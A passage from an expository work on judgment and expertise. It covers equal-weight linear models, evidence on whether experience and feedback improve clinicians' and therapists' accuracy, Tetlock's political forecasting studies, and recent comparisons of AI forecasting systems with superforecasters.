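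Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that people can often do without fitted weights. The method is to put every cue on the same scale, turn each one so that a higher value points to a better outcome, and add them up with equal weights. Dawes compared the correlations with the outcome:

| Task | Judges | Copy of the judge | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
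|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's psychologists) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades (judges at Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students (Oregon) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the judges in all three tasks and beat fitted weights in two. The reason is that the exact weights matter less than one might expect when the cues all point the same way. Suppose three cues have correlations of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 with the outcome, and each pair of cues has a correlation of 0.3. The validity of the equal-weight sum is the total of the three correlations divided by the standard deviation of the sum:

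(0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2) / √(3 + 6 × 0.3) = 0.41

The best possible weights would give 0.44. But nobody knows the best weights, and weights fitted to 50 cases would on average score only about 0.41 on new ones. With fewer than 50 cases, equal weights would be better, while with thousands, fitted weights would have a small advantage. That advantage can be large if some cues are much more informative than others, as in Goldberg's task. Grove and Meehl found that simple sums of raw scores did worse than fitted weights across their 136 studies.

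Someone still has to choose the cues and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Some of the neonatal nurses' cues were the opposite of the signs in adults, so an equal-weight formula built from a textbook on adults would have counted those cues in the wrong direction. Blood tests, which are recorded outcomes, could have exposed the error. For organizations with few cases of their own, Kuncel and colleagues suggest taking weights from published research or averaging the weights that several experts propose. Published weights are based on outcomes that somebody else recorded, but the experts may propose weights without using any recorded outcomes.

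No one can measure the accuracy of an equal-weight formula without outcomes either. If the formula ranks an applicant highly and the recruiter doesn't, the firm knows that the rankings differ, but not which is right. The record in similar jobs is a good reason to favor the formula, but the firm would have to start recording how its employees perform to find out whether that was the right choice.

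## Testing whether experience and feedback improve accuracy

An organization that records outcomes can also check whether its experts are getting better. If expertise comes from good feedback, accuracy should improve with experience in jobs where feedback is good, but hardly at all where it is poor. People who start to receive feedback should also become more accurate. The evidence fits the first prediction fairly well, but the second holds only some of the time.

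### Years in the job

Clinicians in mental health seldom find out whether a diagnosis or prognosis was right, so experience shouldn't improve their accuracy much. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler et al., 2009) pooled 75 studies that related the experience of 4,607 clinicians to the accuracy of their judgments. Experienced clinicians were more accurate by an average of 0.12 standard deviations (d = 0.12). With a difference of that size, an experienced clinician picked at random would be more accurate than an inexperienced one about 53% of the time.

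Those studies ended in 1996. *Experience in Clinical Judgment* (2014) repeated the analysis on studies from 1997 to 2010, which covered 6,685 clinicians, and found d = 0.16. But many comparisons in this literature cover a narrow range of experience, and most of the gain may come at the very start. One 1988 study compared people with no clinical experience to people with a great deal and found d = 1.71.

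Physicians appear to get worse. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, collected 62 evaluations that related years in practice, or age, to some measure of performance:

| As experience increased, performance | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| fell on every measure | 32 |
| fell on some measures and showed no association on others | 13 |
| rose, then fell | 2 |
| showed no association | 13 |
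| rose on some measures and showed no association on others | 1 |
| rose on every measure | 1 |

Most of these evaluations didn't measure judgment. Twelve tested knowledge, such as when to transfuse blood or which heart attack treatments work, and 43 measured adherence to standards of care. A physician who trained before a treatment existed can fail such a test without having lost any skill. Choudhry and colleagues note that experienced physicians may still be better at diagnosis or at handling complex cases, and that nobody had rigorously assessed this.

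Newer reviews suggest that the type of work matters. *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021) found no clear association between experience and quality overall, but it did find that experienced physicians provided safer care, particularly in surgery. Heybati, Jacox and colleagues (2026), in *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 17 observational studies with 7.3 million patients. Older surgeons' patients generally had lower mortality, though results for deaths around the time of the operation were inconsistent. In the three studies of medical rather than surgical care, younger physicians' patients had lower mortality.

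This is roughly what we would expect if feedback matters. A surgeon who cuts a blood vessel sees the bleeding at once, while an internist who prescribes a slightly inferior drug may never find out. But surgeons also develop manual skill, and those who do badly may stop operating. *The Power of Heuristics in Predicting Fracture Nonunion* (2025) comes closer to testing judgment alone. Clinicians predicted which broken bones would fail to heal, which takes months to become clear. Their years of experience did not correlate significantly with their accuracy. When they revised a prediction after learning how the operation had gone, the revision was as likely to make it less accurate as more accurate.

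### Following the same people

Nearly all of this evidence compares juniors with seniors at one point in time, and the two groups differ in more than experience. *Expertise in Clinical Psychology* gave a complex case to advanced students, trainee therapists and experienced therapists. The trainees did best, while the experienced therapists' work ranged from almost exemplary to a failure to diagnose the patient correctly. Skill may fade after training, or the trainees may have attended a better program that taught them to write up cases in the way the researchers were scoring.

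People leaving the profession can create the opposite illusion. Suppose a clinic hires twelve therapists. Six produce an average improvement of 0.8 standard deviations in their patients, the other six produce 1.0, and none of them gets better or worse with experience. If four of the weaker six leave within ten years, the remaining eight will average 0.95. Twelve new hires like the original group will average 0.90, so experience will seem to have improved the therapists' results.

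Following the same people removes both problems, because it compares each therapist with that therapist's own past. Simon Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues (2016), in *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?*, did this with 170 therapists at a university counseling center. Their 6,591 patients filled in a questionnaire about their symptoms before each session. The center assigned patients mainly by who had a free slot, so senior therapists didn't systematically get the hard cases. The model was:

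Y_ij = γ_00 + γ_10·Time + U_0j + U_1j·Time + e_ij

Y_ij is the improvement of patient i under therapist j, in standard deviations. γ_00 is the average improvement among therapists' first patients in the data, and γ_10 is the average change per year of experience. U_0j and U_1j allow each therapist to start at a different level and change at a different rate, and e_ij is everything else about the patient. If therapists learn from experience, γ_10 should be positive.

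The estimated change was −0.012, meaning that therapists became very slightly less effective each year, although therapy was working: patients improved by 0.94 standard deviations on average. The decline remained after adjusting for how ill patients were at the start, the number of sessions, the therapist's caseload and several other factors. As therapists gained experience, their patients did become slightly less likely to quit after one or two sessions. FORRT's *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a 2022 repeat of the study that largely found no association between experience and outcome. It is therefore safer to conclude that therapists did not improve than that they declined.

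If the therapists' true trends follow a bell curve, the model's estimate of how much those trends varied implies that about a quarter of the therapists improved, most of them very little. A larger share, 67 of the 170 (39%), had rising results against the overall trend, but half of the therapists had seen 19 patients or fewer. With so few patients, a therapist who never changed would be about as likely to show rising results as falling ones.

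The study had, on average, under five years of data per therapist, so it provides little evidence about whole careers. Because it followed therapists over time, it also can't separate the effects of experience from changes in the world, such as students arriving with harder problems in later years. And a patient's recovery depends on much more than the accuracy of the therapist's judgments.

The result is awkward for the feedback theory because these therapists had feedback. They could see their patients' scores in real time and use them as they saw fit. The scores may have been too noisy to teach them much. Differences between therapists accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how much patients improved. If a therapist is one standard deviation more skilled than average, each patient improves by only about 0.11 more on average, while patients' results vary with a standard deviation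 of 1.1. By the same calculation that gave the number of forecasts needed to beat the base rate, showing that this therapist is above average would take (2.8 × 1.1 / 0.11)², or about 800 patients, and the busiest therapist in the study saw 360.

### When added feedback helps

Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, pooled 607 effects from experiments on giving people feedback. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but more than a third of the interventions made it worse. Neither chance nor whether the feedback was praise or criticism could explain these declines.

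Kluger and DeNisi theorized that feedback works by shifting attention. When it shifts attention to the task, people look for a better way to do it, but when it shifts attention to themselves, they think about their standing or abilities and have less attention left for the work. Kluger and DeNisi expected the largest gains on familiar tasks, from feedback that helps people learn the task and shows how fast they are closing the gap to a goal. A league table of reviewers would do neither and would draw their attention to their rank. The evidence covers many kinds of performance, including simple physical and memory tasks, so the average effect of 0.41 is a poor guide to how much feedback would improve expert judgment.

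Research on audit and feedback is closer to professional work. In these studies, health professionals receive reports comparing their practice with a standard. A 2012 Cochrane review of 140 trials found that the share of care meeting the standard rose by a median of 4.3 percentage points, though a quarter of the effects were 0.5 points or less. Feedback worked better when professionals were initially performing poorly, when it came more than once and from a supervisor or colleague, and when it included targets and a plan. The 2025 update, which covered 292 studies, found an average gain of about six points. A gain of that size can be valuable across a health system, but physicians can follow guidelines more often without getting better at diagnosis.

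A second 2016 study of therapists followed 153 of them at an agency in Calgary for seven years. This agency also collected patients' scores, but it added regular consultation about the scores and practice aimed at each therapist's weak points. The therapists improved by 0.034 standard deviations a year. If that continued for ten years, the gain would be about a third of a standard deviation, which is worthwhile because the treatment's whole effect is only about one standard deviation. The evidence is thin, because the result only just reached statistical significance and the agency had no comparison group. Still, it suggests that how people use the scores matters more than whether they can see them.

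### Learning the outcome and learning the cues

Outcome feedback and information about cues differ greatly in how much they teach. An example of outcome feedback is telling a physician that a patient came back to hospital. Information about a cue might be that patients who live alone come back twice as often as others.

Suppose living alone raises the risk of readmission from 5% to 10%. A colleague with the hospital's data can explain this to a physician in one sentence. To have an 80% chance of detecting it from outcomes alone, the physician would need to see about 430 patients who live alone and 430 who don't, remember them all accurately, and already suspect that living alone mattered.

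Seeing outcomes can even make judgments less accurate. In a 1973 laboratory experiment, Kenneth Hammond and colleagues found that people who already knew how the cues related to the outcome did worse if they also saw the outcome after each judgment. In lens model terms, their knowledge (G) was fine, but their consistency (R_s) suffered because they kept adjusting the weights they gave the cues in response to noise, much as a forecaster might abandon a good rule after one surprising storm.

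Information about cues helps beginners most. Larrick and Feiler describe a study of skin diseases in which residents diagnosed more accurately if they read a list of the visible signs before seeing the photograph, while family physicians and dermatologists became less accurate. Every sign on the list was present, but only some were relevant, and the list seems to have disrupted the routine that the experienced physicians already had for finding those.

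When the visual signs are strong, feedback on outcomes can be enough to teach accurate judgment. In 2015, a team led by the pathologist Richard Levenson trained pigeons to sort microscope images of breast tissue into benign and malignant. The birds got food when they pecked the correct button and had no other instruction. Within about two weeks, they went from chance to around 85% correct, and they did nearly as well on images they had never seen. They also learned to spot the tiny calcium deposits that can indicate cancer on a mammogram. But when the team showed them suspicious masses on mammograms, which radiologists also find hard to classify, the birds memorized the training images and did no better than chance on new ones.

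The last result is a warning for anyone who trains human readers on cases with known answers. The birds that had memorized the answers to the practice images seemed to be acquiring a skill, and only tests on new images showed that they weren't.

### Practice by design

The psychologist Anders Ericsson argued that people don't have to rely on their jobs for good feedback, because a teacher can design practice that provides it, which he called deliberate practice. The learner works with full attention on a specific task just beyond what they can do reliably, gets immediate feedback, and repeats the task with gradual refinements. Ordinary experience rarely works like this. Most drivers stop improving once they can get to work safely, and as Larrick and Feiler point out, 10,000 hours of elementary medical cases won't prepare a physician for hard ones.

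Designed practice can fix several faults of natural feedback at once. A radiologist might wait years to see 50 examples of a rare tumor and never learn the outcome of half of them. A teacher with an archive can show all 50 in an afternoon, mixed with look-alikes, and give the answer after each.

Researchers agree that practice of this kind helps, but disagree about how much of the difference between people it explains. Ericsson's best-known evidence is that top performers in fields such as music and chess had usually practised for about ten years, or 10,000 hours. But these studies started with people who had succeeded. People with natural ability are more likely to get encouragement and carry on, so 10,000 hours may be what a gifted person needs rather than what would turn an average person into a master. The number varies even among the gifted, and some chess players have become grandmasters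 after about 3,000 hours.

In 2014, Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald pooled 88 studies and estimated that deliberate practice explained 26% of the variation in performance in games, 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and less than 1% in the professions. Ericsson objected that many of the studies included activities that weren't deliberate practice, because no teacher had designed them for the learner. This objection is fair, especially for the professions, because if hardly anyone in a profession practises deliberately, deliberate practice can't explain much of the variation there, however effective it would be. But under the strict definition, there is little direct evidence for or against its effect on professional judgment.

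In the same meta-analysis, practice explained 24% of the variation in performance in highly predictable activities but only 4% in the least predictable ones, where there are fewer reliable signs to learn.

### The dispute over psychotherapists

In 2014, Terence Tracey and colleagues argued in *American Psychologist* that psychotherapists had not been shown to have expertise, in the sense of skill that grows with experience. They blamed poor information about outcomes and therapists' tendency to interpret the feedback they do get as confirmation. James Shanteau had earlier listed clinical psychologists among the professionals who perform badly. He and David Weiss replied that a profession's average performance doesn't determine whether particular members are experts.

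In *Therapist Expertise in Psychotherapy Revisited*, Hill, Spiegel and colleagues attribute the lack of evidence to poor definitions of expertise. They define it as the highest levels of skill in conducting therapy and propose assessing it by several criteria, including how therapists perform in sessions, how they think about cases and how their clients fare.

There is a good case against judging therapists by client outcomes alone. A client who loses a job or a marriage halfway through treatment may get worse even with an excellent therapist. Only about 1% of the variation in outcomes is due to therapists, so outcomes can hide a real difference in skill. There is also evidence that raters can detect that difference. In a 2009 study by Timothy Anderson and colleagues, 25 therapists responded to filmed clips of difficult clients, and raters scored their interpersonal skill. Therapists with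 higher scores had clients who improved more.

But that study is persuasive because the ratings predicted outcomes. Without such a check, raters might agree about what good therapy is and all be wrong. Hill and colleagues' criteria also include credentials, reputation and self-assessment, and Burgman's experiments are a good reason to distrust the last two. Goldberg and colleagues cite a survey of more than 4,000 therapists, most of whom felt that they had developed over their careers. In a 2005 study, therapists were asked to predict which of 550 clients would get worse. Forty did, but the therapists named only three clients and were right about one of them.

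So both sides can be right. Some therapists are probably more skilled than others, but experience probably isn't the reason. When outcomes are too noisy for researchers to identify the good therapists, they are also too noisy for therapists to learn from without help. The claim that experience builds expertise would be much stronger if researchers followed therapists for a decade, had raters score recordings without knowing when each was made, and found that the scores rose along with clients' results.

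### A test for an organization's reviewers

An organization can run a version of this test in a few months if it has old cases with known answers. Suppose an insurer employs 60 people who review claims for fraud, and investigators have determined whether a few thousand past claims were fraudulent. These should include claims that the reviewers passed. Otherwise the test would cover only claims they flagged, as their feedback on the job does.

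1. Divide the claims at random into a first test, a practice set and a final test, so that no reviewer sees the same claim twice.
2. Have everyone take the first test without feedback, giving a probability of fraud for each claim.
3. Assign the reviewers at random to three groups of 20. All of them work through the practice set. One group gets no answers, the second learns whether each claim was fraudulent, and the third also learns which signs pointed which way.
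4. Give everyone the final test, again without feedback, and another set of new claims three months later.
5. Compare how much each group's scores changed.

People often do better on a second test simply because they are used to it, so the group without answers is needed for comparison. Random assignment prevents the keenest reviewers from volunteering for feedback and making it look more effective than it is.

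With 100 claims in each test and reviewers who are right about 70% of the time, this design would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about six percentage points between two groups. With 400 claims per test, it could detect a difference of about four points. An insurer with only ten reviewers could randomly choose which types of claim each reviewer gets feedback on, then compare accuracy on the types with and without feedback. This comparison would underestimate the benefit of feedback if lessons about car claims also helped with house claims.

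If only the third group improves, outcomes alone are probably too noisy to learn from, and the insurer should teach the signs. If no group improves, the insurer can fit a formula to the practice claims and try it on the final test to help determine whether the training failed or the files contain too little information. If the files contain too little, the money would be better spent on investigators.

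The insurer can also use the first test to compare accuracy with years in the job, though only across different people. To see whether individual reviewers improve, it could slip a few settled claims into their normal work every month and track each reviewer's scores.

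## Scoring political and long-range forecasters

An insurer can test its reviewers on thousands of old claims that investigators have already settled. A foreign ministry has no such archive for testing its political analysts, whose predictions are often too vague to score or concern events years away. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has spent about four decades finding ways to score such predictions. His first large study suggested that experts could barely predict political events, but his later work found people who could predict them, at least over a few months.

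### Making political judgment scorable

In the 1980s, Tetlock noticed that neither liberal nor conservative experts had foreseen Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet Union, yet both camps soon explained how the reforms fitted what they already believed. The Long Now Foundation's (2007) summary of a talk by Tetlock mentions one of the usual excuses for a failed prediction, that events will prove it right later. Once Tetlock had tenure, he started a long project to score experts' predictions.

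Nobody can score the prediction that tensions in a region are likely to rise. It has no deadline and no measure of tension, and "likely" could mean 55% or 95%. A forecast with a number and a date can still be hard to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual population was about 6.1 billion. Readers would disagree about whether the forecast succeeded, because it came with no probability or margin of error.

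In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) say a question must be clear enough for a clairvoyant to answer without asking what it means. Tetlock's question about the spread of nuclear weapons, for example, was whether a country would officially declare that it had them and back this up with at least one verifiable test explosion. That settled in advance how to count Israel, which has never admitted to its arsenal.

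For the main study, published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock gave people three possible outcomes and asked them to rate the likelihood of each from 0 to 10. Collins gives the example of whether a country's GDP growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Exactly one of the three must happen, so ratings that add up to 10 can be treated as probabilities.

Tetlock also compared the experts' scores with those of several mindless strategies on the same questions, including guessing at random, predicting whatever usually happens, and assuming that recent trends would continue. He needed this comparison because a forecaster can often be right without knowing anything about a country. For example, a government that has lasted thirty years will probably last another year, so an analyst who predicts this every January will usually be correct.

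### What the experts' scores showed

In all, 284 experts made some 28,000 forecasts, most of them for the next one to five years. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the average expert was slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than simple extrapolation. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* lists some of the scores, on a scale where higher is better:

| Forecaster | Score |
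|---|---|
| Base rates from the recent past, broad version | −0.045 |
| Base rates from the recent past, narrow version | −0.025 |
| Random guessing | −0.01 |
| Human experts | 0.00 |
| Contemporary base rates | 0.00 |
| Aggressive extrapolation of each case | 0.025 |

Two of the base-rate rules did worse than random guessing, so not every simple rule beats an expert. But extrapolation beat the experts, and Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that formal statistical models beat them by a wide margin.

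Some knowledge did help. Kay, an economist and newspaper columnist, reports that undergraduates who had read only a one-page summary of the issues did much worse than "dilettantes", who knew what a diligent newspaper reader would know. But the experts had little advantage over the dilettantes, and more famous experts made worse forecasts.

The comparison with random guessing is less damning to experts than it sounds, because the guesser chooses among three options drawn up by someone who understood the subject. If Tetlock had asked an open question, such as who would be prime minister in three years, a random guesser would almost never have been right. Collins notes that the economist Bryan Caplan also thinks Tetlock was too hard on experts. Tetlock and his co-authors now say that reviewers exaggerated how badly the experts did. In their summary, specialists struggled to beat experts from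 other fields, and had trouble beating base rates when they predicted changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators.

Differences in accuracy among the experts had more to do with how they thought than with what they knew. Tetlock divided them into hedgehogs and foxes, after an old line that the fox knows many things and the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs applied a single idea to everything, while foxes combined information from many sources and were more willing to change their minds. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination. According to Slate Star Codex, hedgehogs did worse than random guessing and foxes did a little better. Tetlock had not predicted this pattern before finding it in the data, so it needed confirming with other forecasters. It plausibly explains why famous experts did worse, since confident people with one big idea make better television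 guests.

Kahneman and Klein went further, blaming the environment and calling long-term forecasting of political events "simply impossible". They asked readers to imagine that the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would have been very different, they argued, but nobody could say how.

The argument that events are too unpredictable to forecast is a good one about the course of a century, but much weaker about whether a government will last three more years. Statistical models beat the experts by a wide margin, so unpredictability can't be the whole explanation for the experts' failure. Missing feedback could also explain it.

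### The intelligence tournaments

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that the country had weapons of mass destruction. In 2011 their research agency, IARPA, began a four-year tournament in which university teams competed to forecast hundreds of world events. The questions were precisely worded and usually closed within a year. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led a team called the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. The volunteers could update their forecasts whenever they liked, and the project gave each a Brier score.

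After the first year, the project picked out the top 2% of its forecasters, called them superforecasters, and put them together in elite teams. If they had just been lucky, nearly all of them would have fallen out of the top 2% the next year. Tetlock found that about 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2% from one year to the next, and that individuals' accuracy in successive years correlated at about 0.65. Some of that persistence may be due to their new teammates, but elite teams can't explain why the scores of ordinary forecasters were also fairly stable.

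The project randomly assigned other volunteers to receive training or not, and to work in teams or alone. Training took about an hour and covered techniques such as starting from base rates. Tetlock and colleagues estimate that training improved accuracy by 8–12%, compared with 25–40% from selecting superforecasters. Teams were on average about 23% more accurate than people working alone. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, calls these trials the strongest randomized evidence it knows of that teams outperform individuals.

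The best-known claim about superforecasters, which the publisher of Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015) repeats, is that they outperform professional intelligence analysts who have access to classified data. The comparison behind this claim set the Good Judgment Project's best method of combining many forecasts against the prices in an internal market where analysts traded. Thinly traded markets tend to do worse than carefully combined forecasts, so the difference in method probably accounts for some of the gap.

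### Did scoring create the missing feedback?

The tournament results are consistent with Kahneman and Klein's two conditions. Kahneman and Klein had called long-term forecasting impossible, but most of the tournament questions covered only months, and the organizers had built something close to a feedback-rich domain. A tournament forecaster could learn the outcomes of a hundred predictions in one year, each with a score, while an analyst at a ministry might learn the clear outcomes of only a few in several years.

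It is less clear that the feedback made the superforecasters good. They stood out in the first year, before most could have learned much from their scores, and selecting strong forecasters improved accuracy far more than training did. This suggests scoring mainly identified people who already had good habits, such as checking how often similar events happen and adjusting their estimates in small steps as news arrives.

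These habits also have little to do with the recognition that lets a nurse see that an infant is ill. Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, and tournament forecasters had time to look things up and calculate. A forecaster who starts with the published frequency of coups relies on outcomes that other people recorded.

All the forecasters in the tournament received scores, so we can't tell from its results how much they learned from their scores. An organizer could find out by withholding scores from a random half of new forecasters for a year. Even if both halves ended up equally accurate, a ministry would have good reason to score its analysts, because it would learn which ones to listen to.

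### Accuracy over 5, 10 and 25 years

The experts in *Expert Political Judgment* became less accurate the further ahead they forecast, at a rate that depended on the region and the kind of event. Superforecasters also became less accurate at longer ranges, but their forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than those ordinary forecasters made 100 days ahead.

In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups of forecasters how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about secessions and border changes. All the outcomes were known by 2022. He avoided questions that were hopelessly hard, such as who would be the American president in 25 years, and ones that were too easy, such as whether Iceland would build a nuclear bomb.

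Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Fifteen of these counted as experts on nuclear proliferation and nine as experts on borders, by their own account of their work. All of them worked fast, at about a minute per country. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, were:

| Question | Years ahead | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
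| | 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| | 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders and secession | 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| | 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The base-rate rule had an unfair advantage because Tetlock and colleagues set it to the frequency of change that later occurred, which nobody could have known at the time. The proliferation experts still beat it easily at 10 and 25 years. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that became nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for non-experts. The experts also raised fewer false alarms. When they put the chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts.

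The raw scores make the decline over time look steeper than it was, because more countries change in 25 years than in ten. The skill score partly corrects for this. For the proliferation experts, it fell from roughly 0.7 at ten years to a still considerable 0.5 at 25. For borders, experts and non-experts alike scored about a third at both five and ten years, but showed little skill at 25 years, when the score dropped to roughly 0.1.

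However, the evidence on proliferation rests on three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Pakistan's 1998 tests count as a correct answer to five questions, because Tetlock had asked about Pakistan in both years and over several periods. The significance tests treat each question as a separate case, which makes the experts' lead look more certain than it is. Tetlock and colleagues also describe the questions as easy and the period as placid. They checked whether the experts led only because they knew which countries to rule out, such as Brazil and Sweden. The experts kept their lead when only the three new nuclear powers counted as hard cases, and also when the hard cases included Iran or several other suspects.

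The experts can't have learned this skill through practice, because new nuclear powers are too rare. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a few questions could reproduce the experts' forecasts. On their checklist, the risk is high if a country has an active weapons program and feels that its existence is threatened, and if alliances couldn't reassure it and sanctions, military strikes or economic help couldn't persuade it to stop. This checklist resembles Dawes's equal-weight sums. Experts on borders may have had no comparable list, because the causes of secession are less well understood than the requirements for building a bomb.

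Long-range forecasts also require some arithmetic. If the chance of an event in any five-year period is f, and the risk stays constant, the chance that it happens at least once in T such periods is:

1 − (1 − f)^T

If the risk is the same in every five-year period, a 10% risk over five years becomes 41% over 25. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their estimates too little for the longer periods, though the proliferation experts came closest to this formula.

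Even a long record covers only one course of history. In 1997 the proliferation experts gave nuclear war a 5% chance within ten years, and the non-experts gave it 13%. No war came, so the experts scored better. If war had broken out before 2007, the experts would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73 for the non-experts. Nobody can tell from the outcome whether the true risk was well under 5% or the world was lucky.

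### Forecasts of catastrophe and of AI progress

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics and AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. The two groups discussed their reasons for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much.

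The tournament's early results have not settled the dispute. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had been resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the scores. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual did not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of the group's forecasts was much more accurate than an individual's and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or slow trends that continued, which favors such rules.

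On AI, both groups expected too little. They gave these probabilities to what happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

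The experts were clearly closer on these four questions, but this gives only limited support to their long-range fears about AI. The questions are hardly independent, because rapid general progress in language models lay behind all of them. On climate technology, the experts were further off than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast had been $3.50 and the superforecasters' $4.50. Perhaps the experts expected fast progress in both fields and were right only about AI.

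The institute also tested whether people with better short-range scores held different views of long-range risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so neither optimists nor pessimists about human extinction can cite these scores in their favor. With only 38 questions, however, individual scores are noisy enough to hide a modest relationship. The next large group of questions will resolve in 2030.

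Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics that year. AI had solved one by November. A forecaster with an excellent overall record can evidently make the same mistake about one subject year after year, so a ministry that wants forecasts of AI should check forecasters' records on AI specifically.

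### AI forecasters against the best humans

In October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead of AI on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing comparison. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models.

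Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected that the human scores dated from 2024, when the superforecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. It also pointed out that one earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, so the model may have been copying them. The institute acknowledged that its comparison grows less reliable as the human scores age, and planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

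The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of old scores by having its best forecasters, called Pros, answer the same live questions as AI systems. The newest results are from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A score of 0 means that the ten best systems together did as well as the ten Pros, and a negative score means that they did worse:

| Season | AI systems' score against Pros |
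|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The difference in the summer was far too small to distinguish from chance. Pros took the top four places on the individual leaderboard, so some people are still better than any single system. Choosing the right systems also matters, because all 274 together scored −12.08. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI held five of the top ten places, including first, in the more open Metaculus Cup in August 2026. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best humans.

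The best AI systems are therefore about as good as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions that resolve within months. AI has no comparable record on questions that take 10 or 25 years to resolve. Policymakers also want conditional forecasts, such as what would happen to crime if a city cut its police budget. The researchers Alexander spoke to thought AI was improving at these but was still worse than top superforecasters.

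Conditional forecasts, such as what would happen if a city cut its budget, are hard to score because the city either makes the cut or doesn't, and no one can rerun history to see the alternative. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to get around this with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and play it forward many times, then score a forecast against the range of outcomes. They will then have to find out whether people who forecast Freeciv well also forecast politics well.

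## Using delayed outcomes and hindsight to check earlier judgments

A forecasting platform asks for a probability and a closing date, which makes later scoring easy. Most professional judgments about the future are looser. A grant panel calls a project promising or a manager calls a supplier reliable, and nobody writes down what would prove them wrong. By the time the outcome arrives, everyone who could assess the judgment knows how things turned out. This knowledge distorts both their memory of what was predictable and their opinion of whoever made the decision. An organization can prevent most of the distortion if it prepares for the check in advance:

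1. Before anyone knows the outcome, the judge records a probability and the main reasons for it.
2. At the same time, the organization decides what will count as the outcome and on what date somebody will look.
3. On that date, a person who hasn't seen the judgment determines what happened.
4. The organization waits until it has many such cases and scores them together.

### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

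The written record protects against hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once we know it. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) gave students a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students read only the account, while others also read a final sentence that reported one of four possible outcomes as true, whether or not it was. All the students then estimated the probability of each outcome.

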